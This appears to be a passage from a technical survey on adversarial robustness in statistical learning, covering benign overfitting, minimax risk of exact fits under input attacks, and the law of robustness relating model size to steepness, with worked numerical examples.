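Hao and Zhang prove that the same thing happens for a broad class of inputs. They assume that each input is a linear combination of independent components whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. They rank the directions by variance and treat the first k as strong, where k is the smallest number for which the remaining variance is at least n times the largest single variance left, up to a constant factor. V is again the total variance of the weak directions. The theorem has five conditions, all of which concern the limit as n grows:

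- The ratio k/n goes to zero, so there is plenty of data for estimating the strong coefficients.
- The ratio n/R goes to zero, where R is V² divided by the sum of the squared weak variances. R is the effective number of weak directions and equals m when their variances are equal.
- The weak directions' share of the true function's variance goes to zero, because the fit cannot learn that share.
- The error from shrinking the strong coefficients goes to zero. This error is (V/n)² times the sum of w⋆ᵢ²/vᵢ over the strong directions, where vᵢ is the variance along direction i.
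- The noise variance σ² is much larger than V/n, so that nσ²/V grows without limit.

The first four conditions make overfitting benign, and the fifth sets the minimum noise level. In the worked example, V/n is 0.01, and noise of that variance would add only 1 to the squared norm, as much as the true coefficients contribute. The noise variance may shrink as n grows, as long as it shrinks more slowly than V/n.

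Under these conditions, the standard risk of the minimum-norm fit goes to zero and A/r² goes to infinity. The proof bounds A from below by a constant times r²nσ²/V, so the adversarial risk grows without limit for any fixed radius, and even for a radius that shrinks slowly enough. The same bound holds for ridge regularization with penalty weight λ up to V/n. Hao and Zhang stress that this happens in heavily overparameterized models, which earlier work on model size and steepness had suggested might be more robust.

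### What ridge can and cannot do

A larger ridge penalty shortens the coefficient vector but also shrinks the signal. Hao and Zhang's second theorem states that, under further conditions, every penalty λ > 0 satisfies

S(λ)/(‖w⋆‖²S(0)) + A(λ)/r² → ∞,

where S(λ) and A(λ) are the risks of the ridge fit and S(0) is the excess standard risk of the exact fit.

One further condition is that the true function must not depend on just a few directions. Enough of the signal and the input variance must remain after the strongest few directions are removed. Another is that a penalty large enough to shrink the clearly strong directions must reduce accuracy far more than one at the level of the weak directions. Finally, the noise must not be so large that it hides the signal in the strongest directions. This upper limit and the minimum noise level together confine σ² to a range.

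Hao and Zhang's result compares the ridge fit's standard risk with that of the exact fit, which goes to zero. If the ridge fit's adversarial risk stays bounded, its standard risk eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of the exact fit's. The ridge fit's standard risk can still go to zero more slowly, so the result is weaker than their description of it, that no penalty makes both risks small.

This happens in one of Hao and Zhang's examples, in which direction i has variance 1/i and the noise variance is 1/log n. With a ridge penalty of λ = n^(−1/8), their upper bound on the standard risk goes to zero, and so does the noise's contribution to the squared norm. Ridge regression therefore achieves a vanishing standard risk and a bounded adversarial risk, but it converges more slowly.

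The second theorem does not cover the worked example, because all of the example's signal is in one direction. In that example, a ridge penalty of 0.09 lowers the attack term from 2.75 to 0.23 and raises the excess standard risk from about 0.001 to 0.008. Hao and Zhang acknowledge that when the variances or the true coefficients decrease quickly, a predictor that keeps only the first few directions does well on both risks, but they object that in general nobody knows how many directions to keep.

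### Very wide two-layer networks

Hao and Zhang extend the first theorem to two-layer networks in the neural tangent kernel regime. These networks are so wide that training barely moves their parameters from their random starting values, so their output is nearly linear in the parameter changes. Gradient descent with small steps then converges to the smallest change that fits the data. The trained network is therefore a minimum-norm linear fit, with the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters in place of x.

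If T is the total variance of all the input directions, the adversarial risk is at least a constant times r²σ²nV/T². This bound reduces to the linear one when the weak directions hold most of the variance. The theorem requires a fixed noise level, a true function that a bounded parameter change can produce, far more input dimensions than examples, and far more than d² neurons. CIFAR-10 images have d = 3,072, so d² is about 9 million.

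The conditions also require T to grow faster than n^(3/4) but more slowly than n. Since V is at most T, the factor nV/T² is smaller than n^(1/4), which is only about 32 for a million examples. The adversarial risk still diverges, but the guaranteed growth is slow. The theorem also assumes that the network's features stay fixed at their random initialization, whereas features in networks of ordinary width usually change during training. The theorem is therefore only weak evidence about practical networks.

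### Why ridge can help without noise

Hao and Zhang find that the minimum-norm fit is robust without noise, because it is then a projection of w⋆ and so is never longer than w⋆. Donhauser, Tifrea and colleagues seem to contradict this in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021), where they prove that a ridge penalty can lower the adversarial risk of linear regression even when every label is correct.

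The inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, the ratio d/n stays fixed as d and n grow, and w⋆ has length 1. The only attacks allowed are perpendicular to w⋆. These attacks don't change the correct answer, so the true function has zero adversarial risk.

Suppose d/n = 4 and r = 0.4. The training inputs span only a quarter of the dimensions, so the noiseless minimum-norm fit recovers a quarter of w⋆ and adds a spurious component of length 0.43 perpendicular to it. Its excess standard risk is 0.75, and Donhauser and colleagues' formula puts its adversarial risk at 1.02, slightly worse than predicting zero everywhere. A ridge penalty of 3.5 shrinks the spurious component from 0.43 to 0.23 and the correct one from 0.25 to 0.125. The standard risk rises to 0.82, but the adversarial risk falls to about 0.96 because the attack acts only on the spurious component.

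Both results can be true because they concern different questions. Hao and Zhang ask whether the coefficient vector becomes much longer than w⋆, and here it does not, since its squared length is 0.25. Donhauser and colleagues ask whether some ridge fit has a lower adversarial risk, and one does, by about 6%. Overfitting is also far from benign in their setting, since the excess standard risk is 0.75, which is most of the risk of predicting zero.

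Noise adds little to the norm of the fit in that setting, because the total variance of the inputs, d, is larger than n. With σ² = 0.2 and d/n = 4, fitting the noise adds only about 0.07 to the squared norm. Noise can inflate the norm without limit only if the directions that absorb it have a total variance that is small compared with nσ².

Donhauser and colleagues also trained small networks to distinguish handwritten ones from threes, after removing images that were hard to fit and so might have been mislabelled or ambiguous. Stopping training early still improved accuracy under attack, by less than about five percentage points. Fitting training data exactly therefore seems to do some harm even when the labels are almost certainly clean.

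### Adversarially trained classifiers that fit the noise

The adversarially trained classifiers of Chen and colleagues are robust even though they also fit noisy labels exactly. This is harder to reconcile with a diverging adversarial risk, but the result concerns classification, where only the sign of x·w matters and doubling w doesn't change the predicted class. Robustness there depends on how far a typical input lies from the boundary between the predicted classes.

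If we classify inputs in the worked example by the sign of the prediction, a shift of 1.66 is enough to change the class of about 90% of them, because the true values are typically around 1. If the true values were close to +10 or −10, the same shift would not change the class of any input.

Chen and colleagues assume a growing gap of this kind. Their two classes are centred on μ and −μ, with random variation of fixed size in every coordinate. For Euclidean attacks, their lower bound on the typical distance to the boundary is of order ‖μ‖²/√d, so it outgrows a fixed radius r if ‖μ‖ grows faster than d^(1/4). They also need at least about n² log n input dimensions, which is millions for n = 1,000.

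In a test of the condition with 50 training examples and 10% label noise, training error was zero in every case. When ‖μ‖ was d^0.3 or d^0.4, the adversarial risk fell steadily towards 0.1 as d grew, which is the best possible against noisy labels. When ‖μ‖ was d^0.2, the risk fell at first and then rose. Even above the threshold, the guaranteed distance grows slowly. It is of order d^0.1 at ‖μ‖ = d^0.3, so increasing it tenfold takes 10 billion times as many dimensions.

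The growing gap between the classes seems to reconcile the two results better than Hao and Zhang's explanation, which is that Chen and colleagues assume little noise. Chen and colleagues' theorem requires only that the noise rate stay below a fixed constant, and their experiments flip a tenth of the labels.

Donhauser and colleagues' classification results support this view. They draw inputs from a single Gaussian and label them by which side of a plane they fall on, so many inputs lie close to the boundary however large d is. They also keep d/n fixed. In this setting, an adversarially trained classifier that fits every label is less robust than one with a ridge penalty, even when the labels are noiseless. In one experiment with 1,000 examples and 8,000 dimensions, flipping a moderate share of the training labels made the unpenalized classifier more robust because it could no longer fit all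 the altered training inputs, though the best ridge penalty improved robustness more.

Adversarial training also behaves differently in regression. For a linear predictor, it minimizes the average of (|yᵢ − xᵢ·w| + r‖w‖)² over the training examples. An exact fit still has a loss of r²‖w‖², so a shorter vector that leaves some error on the labels may have a lower loss, much as in ridge regression. In the worked example, the exact fit no longer minimizes the loss once r exceeds about 0.03.

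### Exact fits that are not linear

Peng and Yang point out that results about particular linear interpolators do not rule out a more robust exact fit. In the worked example, one such fit returns the stored label at each of the 1,000 training inputs and uses the ridge fit with penalty 0.09 everywhere else. It fits every noisy label, but new inputs almost never fall within 0.5 of a training input, so its adversarial risk is about 0.3, against 2.85 for the minimum-norm fit. Unlike the robust classifier on the sphere, it requires no knowledge of the true function. Much of the loss of robustness in this example therefore comes from fitting the noise with a linear function, which cannot change its prediction at one training point without changing it elsewhere.

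## The best any exact fit can do in smooth regression under attack

Results about one exact fit don't rule out a more robust one, so Peng and Yang derived a bound that covers every exact fit in regression when the target can be any smooth function.

### Minimax risk

A method that always predicts zero is perfect when the true function is zero and useless otherwise. To compare methods fairly, statisticians fix a class of functions and judge each method by the function in the class on which it does worst. The minimax risk is the lowest worst-case risk that any method can achieve:

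minimax risk = min over methods f̂ of (max over f⋆ in the class of the risk of f̂ when f⋆ is true).

*Minimax Theory* (Lafferty, Liu and Wasserman, 2010) presents minimax analysis as a way to establish the best possible performance under given assumptions. The proof usually combines two bounds. The lower bound shows that every method has at least a certain error on some function in the class, and the upper bound shows that one method achieves that error across the class, up to a constant factor. Once the bounds match, another method can improve only the constant.

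Taking the minimum only over methods that interpolate gives the best guarantee any exact fit can have. This limit holds for any network architecture and any training procedure. The gap between this minimum and the minimum over all methods is how much the guarantee worsens when we require an exact fit.

Peng and Yang's class contains functions on the unit cube with smoothness β. For β ≤ 1, this means |f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L‖x − z‖^β for all x and z, with the same L for the whole class. Larger values of β also restrict the derivatives. For β = 2, for instance, the slope can change only at a bounded rate. The functions stay between −L and L, and the density of the inputs lies between two positive constants throughout the cube. The noise is Gaussian with variance σ².

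### Three rates

As in the linear case, the risk is the average squared distance from f⋆(x), so it excludes the noise floor. The rates below omit constant factors that do not depend on n or r.

- Without an attack, the minimax risk is n^(−2β/(2β+d)), both for all methods and for exact fits.
- Under attack, the minimax risk over all methods is r^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)).
- Under attack, the minimax risk over exact fits is the same sum plus a noise term. This term is the expected value of the largest ξᵢ² among the training points within r of x, averaged over all x in the cube. It counts as zero where no training point is within reach.

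The first rate is the formal version of benign overfitting. *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?* (Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov, 2018) proved that weighted averages with spikes at the training points achieve this rate for β up to 2. *Benign overfitting and adaptive nonparametric regression* (Chhor, Sigalla and Tsybakov, 2022) extended the result to every β with a fit that is continuous with high probability, and showed how to achieve the rate without knowing β in advance.

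The second rate comes from *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (Peng and Yang, 2025). Suppose f⋆ rises steadily along some direction. When the predictor receives an input x′, the adversary may have moved it there from either of two points up to 2r apart, whose correct answers differ by an amount proportional to r. No single prediction can be close to both. Smoothness beyond β = 1 doesn't remove this term, because even a linear function, which is perfectly smooth, changes by an amount proportional to r between those points.

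The noise term has a short proof. Suppose f⋆ is zero everywhere, so that each label is pure noise and an exact fit must predict ξᵢ at xᵢ. The adversary can move from x to the training point within r whose noise is largest in absolute value. The squared error under attack is therefore at least the largest ξᵢ² within r of x, and averaging this bound gives the noise term.

As in the classification theorem, the bound holds however the fit behaves between training points, and even if the learner knows the true function f⋆. The harm to robustness therefore comes from reproducing the noise, not from having too little data to learn f⋆. Much the same argument works for any other f⋆ in the class that changes little within distance r.

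### Few points within reach, and many

Let m be the expected number of training points within r of x, which is of order nrᵈ when the inputs fill the cube fairly evenly. If m is much smaller than 1, there is usually no training point that close, and there is exactly one with probability about m. That point's expected squared noise is σ², so the noise term is about mσ².

If m is large, the adversary can choose among many errors. A Gaussian error exceeds s in size with probability roughly exp(−s²/2σ²), so about m exp(−s²/2σ²) of the m errors do. This number falls below one near s = σ√(2 log m), so the largest squared error is about 2σ² log m. Nobel's lecture notes *Gaussian Extreme Values* (2023) give the same growth rate for the largest of m Gaussian errors.

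For example, if d = 2, the inputs are spread evenly over the unit square, and the adversary can change each coordinate by up to 0.05, then he can reach any point in a square of side 0.1 around x, which covers a hundredth of the area. The table gives the noise term for an x away from the edges, along with the standard rate for β = 2, which is n^(−2/3).

| Training examples n | Expected points within reach | Noise term | Standard rate |
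|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.10σ² | 0.22 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.85σ² | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.7σ² | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 7.7σ² | 0.0022 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 16σ² | 0.0001 |

Increasing the sample from 100 to 10,000 examples cuts the standard rate by a factor of about 21 and raises the noise term by a factor of nine. A smoothing method averages the 100 labels in the square, so their errors largely cancel. With an exact fit, the adversary can pick the worst of the 100 errors instead. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. A predictor that ignores the data and always outputs zero has a squared error of at most L² under any attack, so with enough data every exact fit has a higher worst-case risk than this predictor.

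More data can also hurt a classifier that fits no noise. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) proves that more training data can raise the error of adversarially trained classifiers on unaltered inputs, depending on the strength of the attack used in training.

Exact fitting also lowers the attack size at which the attack begins to dominate the risk. With β = d = 2 and n = 10,000, and ignoring constants, this threshold is r = n^(−1/3), or about 0.046, for the best unrestricted method and r = n^(−5/6), or about 0.0005, for exact fits. The threshold for exact fits is far less than the typical distance between neighbouring training points. Few inputs have a training point that close, but the errors at those inputs are large enough to outweigh the small standard risk.

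### How loose a fit has to be

Peng and Yang's looser version of interpolation requires the fit to come within a tolerance τ of each label. The noise term then includes only the part of each label's noise that exceeds τ, so ξᵢ² becomes (|ξᵢ| − τ)² when |ξᵢ| > τ and zero otherwise. With 100 points within the attack's reach, the term falls from 7.7σ² for an exact fit to about 3.2σ² at τ = σ, 0.7σ² at τ = 2σ and 0.04σ² at τ = 3σ.

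They prove that the noise term no longer affects the rate once τ is at least a constant times √(log n). But with Gaussian noise, β = d = 2 and n = 10,000, their proof requires a tolerance of about 5.5σ for every attack size. At that tolerance, a near-interpolator need not reproduce any noise, since the true function itself would count as one in all but about 3 training sets in 10,000.

The condition is also close to necessary. If τ grows only as a lower power of log n, such as (log n)^0.4, and there is typically at least one training point within reach, the worst-case risk goes to zero more slowly than any power of n. If τ stays below a small multiple of σ, the risk doesn't go to zero.

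A tolerance for each point is stricter than a limit on the average training error, which people usually monitor. For networks, Peng and Yang assume an average squared training error below a constant times σ²/n, because this forces the fit to be close to every label. With n = 10,000, the average must be less than a ten-thousandth of the noise variance.

An inexact fit can also be somewhat fragile. If its average squared training error is a fifth of the noise floor, then by the triangle inequality its average squared distance from f⋆ at the training inputs is at least about 0.31σ². An adversary who can reach many training points from every input can cause errors of at least roughly that size.

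*Near-Interpolators* (Wang, Sonthalia and Hu, 2024) uses the average version for linear regression. It studies ridge fits whose training error is fixed below the noise floor, with Gaussian inputs whose variance along direction i is i^(−α) for some α > 1. The test error rises only mildly, but the squared length of the coefficient vector grows at least as fast as n^α. That length determines the attack term of a linear fit, so the risk under attack still diverges in this setting when the fit stops a little short of interpolation.

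### An exact fit that attains the bound

Peng and Yang prove the upper bound by constructing a method whose risk matches the lower bound. The method starts with a good smooth estimate, then replaces its values at the training points with the observed values.

A low standard risk is not enough for the smooth estimate. An estimate could be badly wrong at an enormous number of evenly spaced points without any effect on its standard risk, since the points have zero probability, and yet even a minute attack could reach one of them from anywhere. The estimate must therefore keep its largest error within r of each x small. Peng and Yang's 2025 paper builds one as follows:

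1. Divide the cube into cells of width about h, where h is the larger of r and n^(−1/(2β+d)).
2. For each cell, fit a polynomial by weighted least squares to the training points within h of its centre, adding a small penalty if those points do not determine the polynomial well.
3. Use that polynomial for every prediction in the cell.

A stronger attack therefore requires wider smoothing. The method takes β and r as inputs, but a second version chooses its settings from the data and loses at most a logarithmic factor.

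Peng and Yang turn the estimate into an exact fit by replacing its value at each training input with the stored label. For a fit with tolerance τ, they move the value only until it is within τ of the label. The method is the regression counterpart of the amended five-neighbour rule, and it attains the bound because it adds only the errors that interpolation makes unavoidable. It produces single-point spikes, but a continuous or even differentiable fit attains the same rate if its spikes are narrow enough. For β = d = 2 and n = 10,000, that means a radius of order 0.0005. Peng and Yang do not propose the single-point version for practical use.

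### Simulations and a dataset of cars

Peng and Yang run simulations with inputs drawn uniformly from [−2, 2] and a noise variance of 0.5. They test three smooth functions with training sets of 80, 150 and 300 examples, and repeat each setting 100 times. The table gives the median squared error for f⋆(x) = x³ − x with 80 examples.

| Method | r = 0 | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, no interpolation | 0.072 | 0.158 |
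| The same, moved to within 0.91 of each label | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| The same, moved to within 0.3 of each label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Exact fit with spikes, as in Chhor and colleagues | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| One nearest neighbour | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm two-layer network, exact fit | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three methods differ only at the training points, so their results under attack differ only because of the tolerance. The network's result is very unstable, with a standard error of 2.2.

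For f⋆(x) = x + cos(3x) at r = 0.1, as n rises from 80 to 300, the local polynomial's error falls from 0.191 to 0.121, but the error of the exact fit with spikes rises from 1.233 to 2.246. The theory closely predicts this rise. On average, 4 training points are within the attack's reach at n = 80 and 15 at n = 300, which gives noise terms of about 1.17 and 2.20.

The real-data example uses Auto MPG, a dataset of 392 cars, to predict fuel economy. Peng and Yang trained a network with three hidden layers on 300 cars and tested it on the other 92, over 100 random splits. The only inputs were weight and horsepower, both scaled from 0 to 1. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, the median test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. When an adversary could change each input by up to 0.1, it rose from 1.313 to 3.042. The error under attack was lowest at epoch 20, earlier than the ordinary error. With all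 seven predictors, the error under attack rose less sharply.

This agrees with the theory but is weaker evidence than the simulations. Longer training affects other properties of a network besides how closely it fits noise, and nobody knows the true function or the noise level for these cars.

### Where the bound stops being informative

The noise term shrinks quickly as the dimension grows. If 50,000 training images with d = 784 are spread evenly over the unit cube, a smaller cube must have a side of about 0.99 to contain one of them on average. The standard rate, n^(−2β/(2β+d)), is also close to 1, at about 0.95 for β = 2. Even the best unrestricted method can guarantee almost nothing in this setting, so we learn little from comparing exact fits with it.

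Peng and Yang conclude that interpolating networks cannot be optimally robust, whatever their architecture, but their rates support this only for attacks large enough that the noise term dominates the other two. In five or more dimensions, if f⋆ is smooth enough, attacks in some range of sizes hurt every method, but exact fitting does not make the rate any worse at those sizes.

The assumption of bounded density rules out crowded data like those in the classification examples, but the argument for the noise term holds without it if we average over the inputs' actual distribution. The logarithmic growth depends on Gaussian noise. If label errors cannot exceed some fixed size, the noise term levels off at the square of that size.

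When data are spread thinly over many dimensions, the bound does not rule out a robust exact fit, but training may not produce one, as with the minimum-norm linear fit.

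## Model size and the steepness of a function that fits noise

A model with too few parameters may be unable to fit its training data both exactly and robustly, however it is trained. Bubeck and Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) that the fewer parameters a model has, the steeper its function must be to fit noisy labels.

### The law of robustness

Suppose that the inputs have length about 1, the labels lie between −1 and 1, and a model is a family of functions with p adjustable parameters. With high probability over the training data, every function f in the family with an average squared training error of at most σ² − γ satisfies

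Lip(f) ≥ C (γ/σ) √(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant of f, C is a constant, and γ is the margin by which f fits below the noise floor. An exact fit has a margin of about σ², so its Lipschitz constant is at least of order σ√(nd/p).

About n parameters are typically enough to fit n labels. With p = n, however, the law implies a slope of at least order σ√d, and this bound falls to a constant only when p reaches about nd. For pure noise with σ = 1 and d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, a model with one parameter per example must have a slope of at least 10 somewhere. There, moving the input by a tenth of its length changes the prediction by about 1, half the range of the labels.

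The law holds for every function in the family at once, so it applies whatever the training method. Training a large network and then compressing it doesn't help much, because if only s of the p parameters are non-zero, s replaces p in the bound and the original size enters only through a logarithm. The law doesn't constrain a fit that stops at the noise floor, since γ = 0 there.

### Why smooth functions rarely match noise

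The factor d comes from isoperimetry, an assumption about the inputs. It says that any function with Lipschitz constant L stays close to its mean on almost all inputs:

P(|f(x) − E f(x)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

for some constant c that does not grow with d. Gaussian inputs with variance 1/d in each coordinate satisfy this with c = 1, and uniform inputs on a sphere or a suitably scaled cube satisfy it too. In 1,000 dimensions with c = 1, a function with slope 1 differs from its mean by 0.5 or more with a probability of at most about 10⁻⁵⁴. With slope 10 the bound is 0.57, which hardly restricts the function.

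The proof is easiest to follow when every label is a fair coin flip between −1 and 1 and the fit is exact.

1. Choose one function f with Lipschitz constant L before drawing the data. Its mean is at least 1 away from either −1 or 1, say from −1.
2. By isoperimetry, f(x) equals −1 with probability at most 2 exp(−d/(2L²)), taking c = 1.
3. About half of the n labels are −1, and f has to match them all. The chance of this is roughly exp(−nd/(4L²)).
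4. If the model contains N functions with Lipschitz constant at most L, the chance that any of them fits is at most N times as large. A fit is therefore unlikely unless log N is at least about nd/(4L²).
5. Rounding each parameter to one of B values leaves Bᵖ functions, so log N is at most p log B. Hence L must be at least about ½√(nd/(p log B)).

For example, with n = 10,000, d = 1,000 and L = 5, a given function fits all the labels with a probability of about exp(−97,000). If each parameter can take 1,000 values, the model needs about 14,000 parameters to contain enough functions for a fit to be plausible.

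When the training error is below the noise floor but above zero, Bubeck and Sellke use correlation with the noise instead of exact matching. Expanding the squared error shows that the average of ξᵢ(f(xᵢ) − f⋆(xᵢ)) must be at least about γ/2. The true function f⋆ is almost uncorrelated with the noise, so f must be correlated with it. But a smooth function chosen in advance is nearly constant across the inputs, and a constant times the noise averages to nearly zero. Counting functions then gives the same law as before.

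The argument depends on noise because the model might contain a smooth f⋆, which would fit clean labels perfectly. It also depends on a limit on parameter size, because without one a single real number could serve as an index into a list of all smooth functions. Bubeck and Sellke used this idea to build a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter of size up to 2^(2ᵈ). The network can match at least three quarters of up to 2ᵈ/100 random labels, and its slope is at most of order d^(3/2). If the law held for p = 1 without a limit on parameter size, the slope would have to be exponentially large in d.

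The dependence on p is close to the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are at least 1 apart, so we can place a bump of height yᵢ on each training input and let it fall smoothly to zero at distance 1. The sum of the bumps fits every label with a bounded slope and has n(d + 1) parameters. To use fewer parameters, we can first project the inputs onto p/n dimensions. The projected inputs are closer together, so the bumps have to be steeper, by about the amount the law requires.

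### Parameter counts for MNIST

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with an experiment by Madry and colleagues, who trained networks of several sizes on MNIST to resist attacks. Accuracy under attack jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. MNIST has n = 60,000 training images of d = 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. Because images of digits vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could, Bubeck and Sellke instead use an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which puts nd between 0.9 million and 9 million. That range is closer to the experiment than the 60,000 parameters given by the old rule of one parameter per example.

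They call this comparison "highly speculative", and it rests on several substitutions. MNIST has few wrong labels, so they interpret σ² as the error of a reasonably good model on the hard part of the task. The experiment measured accuracy under attack instead of slope, and limited how much each pixel could change instead of limiting the Euclidean distance.

The comparison also uses only the law's rate of growth and ignores its constants. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) derives a version with explicit constants. With c = 1, 60,000 examples, 60,000 parameters and an effective dimension of 150, its lower bound on the slope is at most about 0.012, even if the labels are pure noise. Any function that takes both values −1 and 1 on the unit sphere already has a slope of at least 1, so the proved bound adds no information at this size. Neither Peter's constants nor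 the original ones are meant to be optimal, but the estimate for MNIST is still an extrapolation of the theorem.

For ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, Bubeck and Sellke suggest that a robust model might need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. Networks trained to be robust on ImageNet had 10⁸ to 10⁹ at the time. The estimate assumes an effective dimension of a few thousand. They also cite a study that puts the dimension at about 40, which would reduce the requirement to about 6 × 10⁸ parameters, within the range of those networks.

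### Weaker assumptions

#### Inputs without isoperimetry

Real data may not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu and colleagues dropped the assumption and proved a lower bound of order γ√(n/p) for any inputs in a bounded region. The factor √d disappears because a smooth function can vary a lot on such inputs. For example, if half the inputs are at one point and half at another, the function can take quite different values at the two points.

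Wu and colleagues infer that about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit on general data. This remains possible for some distributions, but the original law still applies wherever isoperimetry holds. Wu and colleagues' bound also guarantees little steepness. Peter proved that a model can fit below the noise floor only if its parameter count times a logarithmic factor exceeds about nγ²/1024. Substituting this condition into the bound, constants included, gives a guaranteed slope of at most about 1 whenever such a fit exists.

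Peter's main result lies between these two cases. It replaces isoperimetry with exponential concentration, in which the chance of a deviation t falls like exp(−√d t/L) instead of exp(−dt²/L²). This covers inputs with heavier tails, such as those with independent Laplace coordinates. It also covers log-concave distributions in general, with an extra factor of √(log d) that an October 2026 proof of the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture removes.

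The original rate then holds under the capacity condition Q ≤ 61n, where Q is roughly the number of parameters p times a logarithm of their range and precision. Since Q is at least about 4p, the condition allows at most about 16 parameters per training example. Except in low dimensions, this excludes models with nd parameters, which are the ones large enough for a smooth fit.

For larger models, Peter's guarantee weakens to order γ√d × n/Q. It falls to a constant when Q is about n√d, well before the model has nd parameters. A counterexample shows that the original rate can fail for larger models, but it requires Q to exceed 2²⁸n and a dimension exponential in Q. Nobody knows whether the original rate holds for Q between 61n and 2²⁸n, or whether similar counterexamples exist in moderate dimensions.

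#### Two-layer networks with arbitrary weights

The law began as a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj about two-layer networks. They proposed that a network with k neurons needs a slope of at least order √(n/k) to fit n random labels. Such a network has about kd parameters, so this is the same rate as √(nd/p). The conjecture covers weights of any size, but Bubeck and Sellke's proof requires bounded weights.

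*A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, July 2026) proves the conjecture up to one logarithmic factor for piecewise-linear activations. An activation is the function each neuron applies to its weighted input. One common piecewise-linear activation is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The proof counts the functions a network can produce rather than the weights it can have.

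In a ReLU network, each neuron bends the output along one flat surface in the input space. At a typical point on that surface, no other neuron bends the output, so none can cancel the bend. If the network's function has Lipschitz constant L, its slope can jump by at most 2L there, which limits the size of the bend regardless of the weights that produced it. Every such function can therefore be described with bounded parameters, so the counting argument applies.

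This argument fails for smooth activations, because two neurons with very large opposite weights can nearly cancel everywhere and leave a function with a small slope. Bubeck and Sellke's counterexample shows that it also cannot extend to three layers for all activations. Shmalo lists three open questions: whether the logarithm is necessary, whether the conjecture holds for smooth activations at moderate widths, and whether networks with far fewer neurons than examples can achieve slopes near √(n/k). For well-separated inputs, he constructs a ReLU network with 2n neurons that fits every label with a slope below 5.

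#### Classifiers

*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) measures the average distance from an input to the nearest point with a different predicted class. It uses this distance rather than the slope of the classifier's score because rescaling the score changes the slope but not the predictions. The paper proves that, under isoperimetry, this distance is at most of order 1/√d for a classifier that fits noisy labels with p ≈ n, and that a larger distance requires p to approach nd. In the paper's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the distance grew with network width.

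However, isoperimetry limits the average distance to the boundary even for classifiers that fit no noise. The distance, counted as positive in one class and negative in the other, has slope at most 1 as a function of the input, so it rarely differs from its mean by much more than 1/√d. If the average distance is much larger than 1/√d, the classifier must put almost every input in the same class. A useful classifier can have a large average distance only if the inputs come from a mixture, such as one cluster per class. Von Berg and colleagues say that their framework extends to mixtures.

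### Steepness and adversarial risk

The law gives only a lower bound on the slope. A larger p lowers that bound, but the slope itself need not fall, so the law does not show that larger models are robust. As Wu and colleagues put it, overparameterization is necessary but not sufficient. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which larger networks were considerably more robust. We would expect this if small size had been an obstacle, but the law does not imply that training will find a smooth fit with the extra parameters.

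The Lipschitz constant is also a worst case over all inputs, including ones that never occur. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy labels exactly even when its average squared slope is exponentially small.

Suppose we take an accurate, smooth function and add bumps so that it fits 60,000 noisy training points spread evenly over the unit sphere in 784 dimensions. If each bump has radius 1, a new input falls inside one with probability below 10⁻³⁷, and an adversary who can move inputs by 0.25 can reach a bump from fewer than 0.05% of inputs. Shrinking the bumps to radius 0.1 makes them ten times steeper, which raises the Lipschitz constant, but it also makes them even harder to reach, which lowers the adversarial risk.

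A small Lipschitz constant L limits the damage an attack can do. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows that an adversary who moves each training input by up to r can raise the average squared training error to at most (√E + Lr)², where E is the error before the attack. For an exact fit, this bound is L²r². But a model with low training error under attack can still be wrong on new inputs. The sum of bumps used to show that the law is nearly tight has a bounded slope, yet it predicts zero for almost every new input because those inputs lie outside all the bumps.

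Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between training error, slope and error under attack a "fantastic open problem". More and colleagues study it by bounding how well smooth functions can fit random signs when an adversary alters the inputs. For the whole class, they recover the n^(1/d) bound of Wu and colleagues, which does not involve p. For functions with small loss under attack, the bound also depends on r. How the number of parameters affects adversarial risk therefore remains open in general.

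### Models that stay fragile at every size

*Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) works out the slope for some models at a typical new input instead of the worst one. It defines the sensitivity at x as the length of x times the slope of f at x. If the sensitivity is 10, moving x by 1% of its length can change the prediction by about 0.1. Since the labels have a fixed scale, a robust model's sensitivity must stay bounded as n and d grow.

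In a random-features model, the input passes through k neurons with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the k coefficients that combine their outputs. Bombari and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the minimum-norm exact fit to noisy labels has sensitivity at least of order n^(1/6) for any k much larger than both n and d. The law's bound for this model, √(nd/k), shrinks towards zero as k grows, but adding neurons does not make the model robust. The n^(1/6) term grows slowly, reaching only 10 at a million examples.

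The theorem requires n to be much smaller than d^(3/2), which is about 22,000 for MNIST, so the full training set is too large. The theorem also requires an activation whose average slope is not zero when its input is a standard Gaussian. The S-shaped function tanh meets this condition, but x² does not, because its positive and negative slopes cancel. In experiments with 400 to 1,600 examples, the sensitivity with tanh levelled off as the number of neurons grew, while with x² it was much lower and kept falling.

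In the proof, the sensitivity comes from the noise. Each label affects the model's slope at a new input, and because the label errors are independent, their effects add up instead of cancelling completely. The activation probably matters because a non-zero average slope passes part of the input through linearly. The model then contains something close to a linear regression, which fits some of the noise, and adding neurons doesn't remove this linear part.

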